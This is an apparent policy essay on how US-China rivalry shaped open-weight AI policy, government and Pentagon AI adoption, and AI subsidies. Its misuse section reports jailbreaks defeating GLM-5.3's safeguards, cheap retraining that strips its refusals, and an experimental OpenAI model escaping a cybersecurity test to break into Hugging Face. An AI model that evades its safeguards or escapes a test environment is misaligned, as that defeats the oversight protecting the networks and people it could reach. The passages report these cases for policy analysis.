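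Policymakers in Washington tend to see a national plan behind China's open models. *Two Loops* (2026), a U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission staff paper quoted by Kotasthane and colleagues, calls Chinese openness "a coherent doctrine". In the first loop, developers around the world improve free models. In the second, Chinese factories and robots that use the models generate data for improving them further. The paper may describe the effects well, but DeepSeek and Alibaba were publishing strong models before the State Council asked for "internationally influential" open-source projects in 2025. Kotasthane and colleagues found no evidence that the party-state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough. They think the government decided to encourage more such releases after seeing how well the world received R1.

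If Chinese companies publish their models mainly because they are behind, they should become less open as they catch up, and there are some signs of this. Moonshot published K3 under a custom licence, and the House chairmen note that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese regulators were asking companies whether foreigners should still be able to download their models freely. Kotasthane and colleagues expect gradual restrictions to begin around late 2028.

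For now, China's government seems to want to keep allowing open releases. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and that other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The exemption protects what companies have already published, which nobody could recall anyway. New models would still need a licence, which officials could refuse.

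### Why American companies publish

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026. The headline of Hindustan Times' *Amazon unveils its own open-weight AI model Ergo, faster chip* (2026) placed the release in a "US tech race with China", but Amazon said it was responding to customers who wanted to run models on their own hardware or adapt them with their own data.

Amazon also has a business reason to release an open model, much like Alibaba's. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has said that free models create demand for computing, and Alibaba's cloud revenue in the quarter to September 2025 was 34% higher than a year earlier. Anyone can download Ergo, but *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon also offers it through its cloud service, Bedrock, and is testing a version about five times as fast that runs on Amazon's own chips. Bedrock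 has sold access to DeepSeek and Qwen models since 2025, so keeping Americans off Chinese AI is presumably not Amazon's main aim.

Ergo's American origin may still help Amazon sell it. Amazon advertised Ergo as the best American open-weight model on all seven coding benchmarks it reported, which matters to customers who cannot or will not use Chinese models. Other customers face a harder choice. In Amazon's own comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on eight of nine public benchmarks, while Ergo won all three of Amazon's internal tests. Amazon kept the data for these tests out of Ergo's training, so memorised answers should not have helped. But it drew the tasks from its own businesses, and other companies' work may differ.

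Most users care more about a model's price than which country it comes from. *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (Chan, 2026) estimates that Chinese models offer about 90% of the capabilities of American ones at a fraction of the cost. American developers of open models therefore have to compete on price with companies that charge almost nothing. That is easier for Amazon, which sells computing, than for OpenAI or Anthropic, which need people to pay for their models.

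### Washington's response in 2026

By 2026 officials were citing competition with China as a reason to promote American open models and to restrict Chinese ones. In early September, Congress advanced a bill that would encourage the adoption of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On 15 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that Chinese companies were distilling closed American models, and that developing more open-source AI at home was key to pushing back (Revell, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, 2026).

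Bessent's two points are in some tension, because a Chinese developer can study and adapt open weights without using fake accounts to collect a model's outputs. His remedy is therefore better suited to winning customers than to staying ahead in the race.

The House chairmen published their report on 20 November. Their main comparison was with the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap equipment spread through rural American phone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. They made 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones:

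- start an American open-weight AI initiative
- set a standard for recording where models come from, and require an "AI bill of materials"
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
- evaluate Chinese models systematically

The chairmen are right that models are harder to trace than phone equipment, as the Cursor case shows. But their own evidence suggests that models are much easier to replace. DoorDash told them that one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months to replace, but that it could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. Replacing a model also requires no work on cell towers, and a company with a copy of the weights can keep using them without the supplier.

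CNAS (2026) warns of a subtler kind of dependence, in which widespread use of Chinese systems spreads security weaknesses and the Communist Party's ideology, and gives China leverage, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". There is some evidence for the security claim. Bot Mutiny notes that the House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. This is a good reason to test a model before using it in a power station, but it matters less for a chatbot that helps people rebook a holiday.

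Both the American initiative and the measures to restrict Chinese models are recommendations. The chairmen found that the United States had no open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands. Bot Mutiny reports that the best American model was tenth in the ranking the chairmen consulted, behind six Chinese models. Amazon released Ergo 11 days after the report, too soon for the report to have influenced the release.

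### Are open models exempt from testing?

Trump's June order created a voluntary programme in which the government tests the most capable models before release. In August reporters learned that open-weight models would be exempt, but they described the exemption differently. *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (观察者网, 2026), a Chinese news site's account of a Bloomberg report, says the White House told American companies that their Chinese competitors' open-weight models would not have to be tested. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) says the exemption covers open-weight models made by American companies.

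Both accounts could be true if officials exempted open-weight models as a class. The Chinese account also suggests they did, because it describes the exclusion as a setback for Dario Amodei, who had called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. But nobody outside the government can check. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the framework, and Bot Mutiny has reported that the government is refusing to release a seven-page version in a public records lawsuit. Open-weight models are probably exempt, but the exact scope of the exemption is unknown.

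The exemption would change little for Chinese developers, because few would volunteer their unreleased models to American intelligence agencies. Models exempt from the programme can still be tested. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has evaluated several Chinese models. It tested Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute before the planned release of the weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

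An exemption for American open models would matter more, because testing before release is most useful for models whose weights nobody can recall once they are published. The race argument may have contributed to the exemption. Around the same time, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Palantir, signed a letter urging policymakers not to restrict open weights too early, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said the government wanted to support American open-source AI. But Cairncross also said that regulation stifles growth and is out of date within 48 hours, an objection that doesn't depend on competition with China.

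### Misuse and outside scrutiny

The best recent evidence on the dangers of open weights is about cyberattacks, and much of it concerns GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has long wanted limits on open weights, but CAISI supports its view of the model's abilities, calling GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

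The House report describes a more troubling problem, which no patch can fix. According to Bot Mutiny, someone could retrain GLM-5.3 for an estimated $4,400 so that it refused only 3 to 6% of harmful requests instead of about 95%. Z.ai could improve the safeguards in its next model, but anyone could remove those too.

The models' ability to carry out cyberattacks is still limited. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The testers had deliberately made the network vulnerable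 and given the model access to it, and nobody was defending it. On a harder test of building complete exploits, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 completed none of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models completed 20.

However, real attackers have many badly defended networks to choose from. The House chairmen cite public reports that someone used an open-source Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026.

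Several groups have estimated how far open models trail closed ones in cyber abilities:

| Source | Model or period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Best open models, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 4 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The chairmen wrote that one can no longer assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Their example is GLM-5.3, which they compare to a model Anthropic had announced five months earlier, and five months is not much less than six. More importantly, a lead of about half a year is useful only if the developers who are ahead use it to help people fix their systems. Anthropic gave its model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected defenders first, and according to Fasano and colleagues,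 those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, gave its security partners two weeks.

Defenders use open models too. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. Hall reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions blocked analysis of some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study attacks find it hard to get special access to closed models. Better access for trusted researchers would solve part of this problem without anyone publishing weights, but the developer would still decide whom to trust.

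Outside scrutiny works best when it doesn't depend on the developer's permission. The researchers who found the insecure code could examine the models without asking the companies that made them. Ion Stoica of the University of California, Berkeley, says that restricting American developers would not stop attackers from getting similar abilities elsewhere, and questions whether a few companies should hold the most powerful systems. His first point applies only to models no better than GLM-5.3, which is already public. Delaying the release of stronger models by several months while defenders prepared would preserve most of the benefits of scrutiny and independence.

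### What the argument produced

The race argument has led to many endorsements of open models, but it is much harder to find a release that would not have happened without it. OpenAI included national competition among its reasons for releasing gpt-oss, but R1 had already given it a commercial reason. Amazon's reasons for Ergo do not depend on a rival country. The argument carried little weight with Meta when the company's interests changed, as its move towards closed models shows.

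Open models have received some public money, though not much. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million for the research institute Ai2 to build fully open models for science, $75 million of it from the government. The foundation linked the award to the Action Plan, but the plan had come out only three weeks earlier, and a grant of that size takes longer than that to prepare. The government's share, spread over several years, is well under half the estimated cost of training one frontier open-weight model in 2026.

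The reported exemption from testing may turn out to be the most important result, if competition with China was behind it. It costs the government nothing and removes a possible delay for American developers. But American open models were held back by things other than delays. The House chairmen found that American companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. Skipping a voluntary test does not give an American model any of those advantages.

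## What happened to government use of AI

Most American civilian agencies have to publish a list of their uses of AI every year. These lists show that use grew after Trump tied it to American dominance, but it had been growing at least as fast before. The lists leave out the Pentagon. Its own figures show very rapid growth in 2026, and its leaders talked about a race far more than civilian officials did.

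### Counting civilian uses

Federal agencies' annual lists of their AI uses began with an order that Trump signed near the end of his first term. Each entry is a "use case", which can be anything from a chatbot for thousands of staff to one office's experiment. FedScoop reports roughly 700 use cases for 2023 and 2,133 for 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 for 2025, a 69% rise from 2024.

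NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the 2025 increase. It listed 425 uses, up from 18, because it had started to include research projects, according to a spokeswoman quoted in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the total rose by about half. The other agencies added about 1,070 uses in 2025, compared with over 1,400 added by agencies the year before.

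Changes in reporting also inflated the 2024 total. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by Congress's auditors at GAO, is a better guide to that year. It tracks 11 agencies, whose AI uses nearly doubled from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Their uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. Both increases happened under Biden. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports a 105% rise for 2025, which would be faster, but it starts from a lower count for 2024 (1,757).

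The lists don't show growth speeding up in 2025, as it should have if tying AI to dominance had made a big difference. The comparison is imperfect, because the Biden administration also wanted agencies to use AI partly for national competitiveness, so the race argument was already in use in 2024. Also, Trump's new rules came out in April 2025 and gave agencies up to nine months to change their policies, so some of their effect may appear only in the next list.

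A count of uses is also a poor measure of how much people use AI. Only about half of the entries for 2025 had reached a pilot or full deployment, and a popular chatbot counts the same as a failed experiment. Eric Ueland, a senior official at OMB, the White House budget office, told a conference that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot. Everyday use may therefore have grown much faster than the number of entries.

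### Which safeguards survived

OMB replaced Biden's two memoranda on government AI on 3 April 2025, as Trump's dominance order required. The new memo on use, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), begins with "global AI dominance" but gives mostly domestic reasons, such as better services and value for taxpayers. In a White House (2025) press release, the science adviser Lynne Parker said that promoting American leadership "starts with utilizing these emerging technologies within the Federal Government".

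The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The table draws on the memo and on a comparison in *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026).

| Safeguard | Biden's rules (2024) | Trump's rules (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Impact assessment | Required | Required, with expected benefits and costs, and the signature of an official who accepts the risk |
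| Independent review | By the agency's chief AI officer or an advisory board | By anyone in the agency who did not help develop the system |
| Staff training and human oversight | Required | Required |
| Monitoring after deployment | Continuous | Required, but agencies decide how often and how closely |
| Discrimination | Agencies had to look for it and reduce it | Agencies record possible effects on civil rights |
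| Challenging a decision | Human consideration and a remedy | Human review and an appeal, "when appropriate" |
| Public notice in plain language | Required | Dropped, though agencies must let people send feedback where appropriate |
| Opting out | Required for systems that affect rights | Dropped |
| Pilot projects | No special exemption | Exempt if they are small and short and the chief AI officer approves |

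Most of Biden's structure survived, which supports the argument in Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. The clearest losses are public notice and the right to opt out, which mainly protected people affected by agencies' decisions. It is hard to see how either helped China. Telling someone that AI helped to assess their benefit claim takes an agency a little time and reveals nothing useful to a foreign government. A general dislike of bureaucracy explains these cuts better than competition does.

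The second memo, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers purchasing. Its instruction that agencies buy American AI as far as they can is the part closest to the race argument. It also requires contracts to let the agency test a system regularly, make it possible to change suppliers, and stop a supplier from training its public models on the agency's non-public data without consent.

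OMB also went further on openness than the Action Plan did three months later. It told agencies to share the AI models and code developed for them with the rest of the government, and to publish the code as open source where practicable. Its main stated reason was to save money through reuse.

The written safeguards are fairly strong, but Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use in 2025 lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing their risks. An agency may have tested a system even if the entry is missing, but outsiders cannot tell.

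Agencies can also avoid the rules by deciding that a system is not high-impact. Brookings tracked 207 systems that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024 and found that 32 had lost the stricter label by 2025. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement systems at the Department of Justice. The usual explanation was that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on Biden's rules, told FedScoop that this wording could be a loophole, since most such systems inform a person who then decides. When the compliance deadline arrived in April 2026, several agencies edited their lists of AI systems. Some added detail, and some removed the high-impact label.

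Agencies were complying poorly with federal AI policies before Trump's push for dominance. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions those earlier policies required and found that nearly half of agencies had not published a list of their AI uses.

### ChatGPT for a dollar

Low prices probably did more than rivalry to spread chatbots through civilian agencies. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, made a deal with OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 a year per agency. The earlier price was $191 per user, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. Other developers offered similar deals. Google charged $0.47 per agency, and Elon Musk's xAI charged $0.42 (GSA, 2025).

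Washington Technology's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* (2025) quotes Michael Rigas, then GSA's acting head, making the race argument. He called the government's effective use of AI "critical to demonstrating we are the world's AI leader". But an official would accept a $191,000 product for $1 even without that argument. The companies also had a commercial reason to offer the discount, because an agency finds it harder to leave a product once its staff are used to it.

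The deals were introductory offers, and some have ended. In September 2026 GSA announced that from October agencies would pay OpenAI for what they used, at half the normal rate. It said the aims were efficiency, better services and savings, and did not name a rival. GSA's price list, *Buy SI*, updated on 25 November, shows a 40% discount from Anthropic until January 2029 and offers from Google and xAI until early 2027. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term GSA now uses for AI.) GSA also warns agencies there that usage costs "can grow quickly". The amount agencies use these tools once they have to pay will be a better test of the tools' value than the number of agencies that took them when they were almost free.

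GSA says its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion, or about $400 for each of the roughly 3.5 million federal employees whose access they widened. The agreements saved that much only if agencies would otherwise have bought the same products at the earlier prices, and most would surely have bought far fewer.

Federal hiring suggests that cutting costs mattered more to the administration than leading in AI. A government trying to outdo China in using AI would want more people who understand it. Brookings reported in April 2026 that agencies had advertised only 160 full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025. In 2024 alone, they had posted 318 listings that mentioned AI skills. The administration also dismissed many recent recruits, who were the easiest to remove, though it later set up a two-year scheme to bring in technologists from industry.

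Some uses served domestic political aims and can be explained without competition from foreign rivals. FedScoop reports that one part of the health department uses AI to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with Trump's orders against diversity programmes.

### Did the tools help?

American agencies have published much more about how many people have access to AI than about what it does for them. OMB requires an estimate of costs and benefits for each high-impact system, but much of the information about these systems is missing. The high-impact rules don't cover most staff chatbots.

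Britain has published better evidence, from a trial in late 2024 in which its government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into office software, for three months. Users estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, which would be a large gain if accurate. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade, which gave out 1,000 licences, found no robust evidence that time savings had made the department more productive. Users liked Copilot for summaries and drafts, but in a small number of observed tasks, people who used it to analyse spreadsheet data were slower and did worse work than those who did not.

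AI models have improved greatly since the British trial, so a new one might well go better, but the trial is still a useful comparison. It ended before Britain's AI plan of January 2025 warned of falling behind, so officials evidently did not need that warning to give AI to 20,000 employees. They also measured some of the results, including disappointing ones, and American agencies could do the same without giving China an advantage.

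### The Pentagon's race

Rivalry is a more natural reason to adopt AI in the armed forces, and Pete Hegseth made it central to a strategy he sent to senior commanders on 9 January 2026. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, headed the document "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" and began by quoting Trump's order. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's guide for contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the strategy was one of three memoranda issued that day, and Hegseth followed them with a speech on 12 January.

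Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Hegseth's view that military AI will be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He wanted the department to treat adoption rates as "decisive variables". He also thought the United States was ahead, and told the military to "build on its lead over our adversaries" in a passage quoted in GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The White House plan had left open whether American forces could slow down if they were ahead, and Hegseth's answer was apparently no. But if the military should hurry whether it is behind or ahead, nothing anyone learns about China could be a reason to take more time.

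Hegseth also set up a "barrier removal SWAT team" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that barriers to data sharing, "test and evaluation" and contracting now count as operational risks. He may have meant that slow testing should become faster, which would be welcome, or that testing is itself a barrier. The team could act on either meaning, at least for tests that the department requires but Congress does not.

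The most visible result of the Pentagon's push is GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff access to commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the department added ChatGPT for unclassified work on 31 August 2026, after months of security testing. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that xAI's Grok was part of the same expansion.

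| Date | Reported use of GenAI.mil | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 users at launch | Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million users | Constantin |
| July 2026 | Almost 1.7 million users | Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* |
| September 2026 | More than 2 million users in one week | Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* |
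| September 2026 | About half a million "power users" | Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* |

These figures may not all measure the same thing. Constantin describes the 1.5 million as daily users, while Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, says that 1.5 million workers use the platform. Still, about two thirds of a workforce of 3 million used it in a single week, a high share for software less than a year old.

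GenAI.mil opened a month before Hegseth issued his strategy, so the strategy did not start this growth, though it may have added to it by requiring commanders to show adoption. But much of the platform's use is for office work. Hale describes officials who were proud of using it to write reports to Congress. Help with long reports that few people will read is appealing regardless of competition with China. This use is riskier than it sounds, because Congress relies on these reports to supervise the Pentagon and may not notice a mistake that is stated confidently.

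Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, argued that it had used too little AI and needed it quickly across the workforce, both for efficiency and for fighting, according to Annett and Giordano in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, used the race argument against people who want AI development to slow down. Graham quotes him as saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". The comparison to disarmament does not fit most proposals for a slowdown very well. Dario Amodei and his critics at the AI Futures Project, for example, were arguing about how fast companies should build more powerful models, and soldiers could go on using the models they already have.

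Rivalry with China also seems to have strengthened an existing case for military AI. On the podcast Computer Says Maybe, the Oxford researcher Lis Siegel says that Eric Schmidt was promoting software and AI for the military as a member of a Pentagon advisory board before he began to warn forcefully about China. The host, Alix Dunn, goes further and says that "beat China" creates a "permission structure" for pushing AI into the most dangerous settings as fast as possible. Hegseth's waivers fit that description, but they do not show how often anyone has used the permission.

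### Maven and the school in Minab

The hardest case is Maven, a system run by Palantir that uses AI to analyse intelligence and help commanders find targets. It predates most of the current talk about a race. The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017, three months before China published its AI plan, although keeping an advantage over capable adversaries was already a concern in the founding memo.

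The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported in November that Maven had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

According to press reports citing American officials, the strike resulted from outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

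Old intelligence can lead to civilian deaths without any AI. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and officials blamed outdated maps. To show that reliance on AI made the difference in Minab, investigators would need to know what Maven displayed about the building, who checked it, how long they had, and what happened to the warnings, none of which is public.

The case does not show that race rhetoric caused the strike. Hegseth issued his strategy only seven weeks before the war, Maven was almost nine years old, and the enemy was Iran, not China. A bombing campaign also creates pressure for speed even without an AI race. The strategy would matter if it had led officials to drop a check, but there is no public evidence that it did. Minab does, however, illustrate the risk of acting on Hegseth's claim that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment.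 When a system helps to strike a thousand targets in a day, even a low error rate can kill many people, and staff have very little time to catch each mistake.

### Is it worse to be slow?

Critics say that rushing to adopt AI can set a country back in the race. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, an essay for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) argue that countries gain power by using AI throughout the economy and public services, which requires public trust. They want independent testing, open rules and protection for workers. They accept that there is a race and want the West to win it, but they disagree with Hegseth about whether safety checks slow a country down.

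Klaassen and McDonald cite a survey in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. They also report that DeepSeek's models had reached 260 Chinese hospitals. These figures suggest that trust and adoption can go together, but they only weakly support the case for testing. They attribute Chinese trust to decades in which technology visibly improved daily life, and they acknowledge that China got there with far weaker protection for privacy and civil liberties. On that account, Americans would come to trust government AI mainly if it worked well for them. Testing helps with that, since people will not trust a system that wrongly cuts off their benefits, but the service also has to be good.

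Supporters of speed reply, correctly, that delay also does harm. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated purchasing rules for a "widening gap" in agencies' adoption of AI. The technologists Brookings interviewed described a cautious culture in which a project often depended on one supportive boss. An army that fields a useful defence a year late may lose people in the meantime.

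Two civilian programmes that Langevin describes show why one speed of adoption will not suit every government use of AI. In each case, an official can weigh the harm from delay against the harm from error without knowing anything about China. REACH VET, at the Department of Veterans Affairs, uses health records to find veterans at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. Delaying such a system by a year could lead to deaths, while a false alarm usually means an unnecessary phone call. A planned Medicare trial would use AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments before patients receive them. An error could deny an elderly patient necessary care, while a few more months of testing would leave the existing process in place.

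The race argument supports the same conclusion in both cases, so it is a poor guide to either. It is more useful for a weapon or a cyberdefence system, where an enemy's progress changes how risky it is to wait. Even there, testing need not take very long or deter users. The Pentagon spent months checking ChatGPT's security before it let staff use it, and GenAI.mil kept gaining users the whole time. But security tests do not measure whether the answers are right. Accuracy would be worth testing next, since 2 million people used the platform in a week.

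## Who receives the benefits

A country can lead in AI without most of its people gaining much from it. The race argument compares countries, so it tends to leave out this possibility. If American companies sell the world's best models, their shareholders and staff gain first. Other Americans gain only if the lead also brings them benefits such as lower prices, jobs, tax revenue or better defence.

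The AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that AI companies benefit from the race argument. Once officials see a developer as a strategic asset, they have a reason to buy from it, invest in it and subsidise it, and they start to view calls for accountability as harmful to the national interest. Eventually the company may seem "too strategically important" to fail, which would leave taxpayers carrying some of its risk. AI Now thinks this support began under Biden with a few conditions, such as using renewable energy, and that Trump increased the support while rolling back the conditions.

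The evidence from disputes over state laws and pre-release testing is mixed on the claim about protection from rules. The claim about failure is a forecast that can be tested only if a company is failing. The claim about public money is easier to check.

### Contracts and tax breaks

Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, examined 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mentioned AI. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion to them, more than ten times the total in the previous review, which covered a shorter period. The contracts' potential value, the most that agencies might eventually pay, was $91.8 billion, and the Department of Defense accounted for 98.9% of it.

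Large, established vendors hold most of the contract value, but 87% of the companies hold only one or two contracts. Denford and colleagues take the many small suppliers as a sign of a healthy market. The number of suppliers shows that small firms can win contracts, but not how much they earn. Spending is a better measure. *Small Business AI Spending FY 2022* (2025), by the market research firm Deltek, reports that small businesses received $1.97 billion, or about a third, of the $5.6 billion that agencies committed to AI in fiscal years 2022 to 2024. Defence accounted for 72% of the $5.6 billion, according to Deltek's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024*. The two research teams used different methods and periods, but the 98.9% figure probably exaggerates the concentration because it depends on contract ceilings that agencies may never reach.

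These sums are modest for the biggest technology companies. The $7.2 billion covers two and a half years and many suppliers, and is less than a tenth of what Microsoft alone spent on AI in 2025. Contracts matter more to defence specialists such as Palantir.

Because the government gets something in return, a contract is a subsidy only if the government overpays, which is more likely when nobody else can bid. Bloomberg Government's *Thousands of Pentagon Vendors Operate Mostly Without Competition* (2026) links a rise in uncompetitive spending to the Pentagon's push for faster buying. In fiscal 2025, 7,294 companies that got at least 90% of their money from a military service without competition received $97 billion, 57% more than the year before. These figures cover all kinds of goods and services, but they suggest that hurrying to buy AI could also reduce competition and make overpaying more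 likely.

States offer data centres a more straightforward subsidy by exempting their equipment from sales tax. Owners replace servers often, so the exemption keeps saving them money long after construction ends. Fortune (2026) cites a Tax Foundation estimate that the owner of a $5 billion data centre could easily spend over $1 billion a year on equipment. With a 6% sales tax, the exemption would save the owner $60 million on each $1 billion spent.

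Several states badly underestimated the cost of the exemptions. The table's figures for Virginia and Texas come from Bloomberg Government. Its Georgia figures come from a release by Good Jobs First, an advocacy group that wants to end the exemptions, which AutoInformed reproduced.

| State | Earlier estimate of annual cost | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | About $100 million | $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025 |
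| Texas | $130 million | Over $1 billion in fiscal 2025 |
| Georgia | About $330 million | $2.5 billion projected for fiscal 2026 |

Another 14 states do not disclose how much they lose to data center tax breaks, according to *Several States Didn't Report Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks, Study Says* (Hardy, 2026).

National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) disputes the word "subsidy" because states almost always exempt business equipment. There is a good economic case for this, since companies pass a tax on equipment on to their customers, who may then pay sales tax again on the product. But Fortune notes that data centres usually have to meet a minimum threshold to qualify, so a small firm with a few servers doesn't get the same treatment. This makes the exemption look more like a favour to large companies. The official figures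 may still overstate the lost revenue, because some data centres would have gone elsewhere without the exemption.

Most of the data centres a state attracts with tax breaks would otherwise have gone to another American state. Bloomberg Government's *States Begin to Rethink Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026) describes fierce competition among state and local governments to attract them. A data centre that moves from Ohio to Indiana doesn't help China, so the race argument gives a state very little reason to outbid its neighbour. If anything, someone who wanted the whole country to gain would want states to stop bidding against each other.

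### When the argument costs companies money

AI Now calls the race argument a "double-edged sword" for the industry. Export controls closed a large market to American hardware companies, and both Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle objected strongly. Nvidia has since promoted "sovereign AI", its term for countries producing AI with their own infrastructure, data and staff. It thereby sells chips to countries that want to depend less on American technology companies.

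A company's strategic importance also gives officials a reason to punish it if it won't cooperate. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the government use its tools for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Denford and colleagues report that Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, effectively ending its work for the Pentagon and other agencies. The break was not permanent everywhere, since Anthropic was on GSA's price list in November. But AI Now's account needs to be qualified, because the state can demand things in return for its support, and a company that refuses may lose that support.

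### Would national growth reach everyone?

The White House has made an economic case for leading in AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which made the countries that industrialised much richer than the rest. It collects estimates of how much AI will raise GDP, ranging from about 1% to more than 45%.

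The estimates are of the effect of using AI, not of being ahead of China. Several, including Goldman Sachs's 7% over ten years, cover the whole world, so they include countries far behind the leaders. If the middle of the range is right, they are good evidence for adopting AI, but they show little about what the United States would lose by coming second.

GDP also doesn't show who gets the money. One study in the collection estimates the long-run gain for the United States at 4.7% if AI mostly replaces skilled labour and 19.5% if it mostly replaces unskilled labour. The national gain would therefore be largest in the case where low-paid workers have the most reason to fear for their wages.

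Trump and the companies seem to recognise that the gains may not spread by themselves. According to a Reuters explainer in The Financial Express, Trump said in June 2026 that he was exploring ways to give the public a stake in leading AI companies, in response to concern that individual Americans would not share in the profits. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed giving the government a stake in the company and hoped other developers would do the same.

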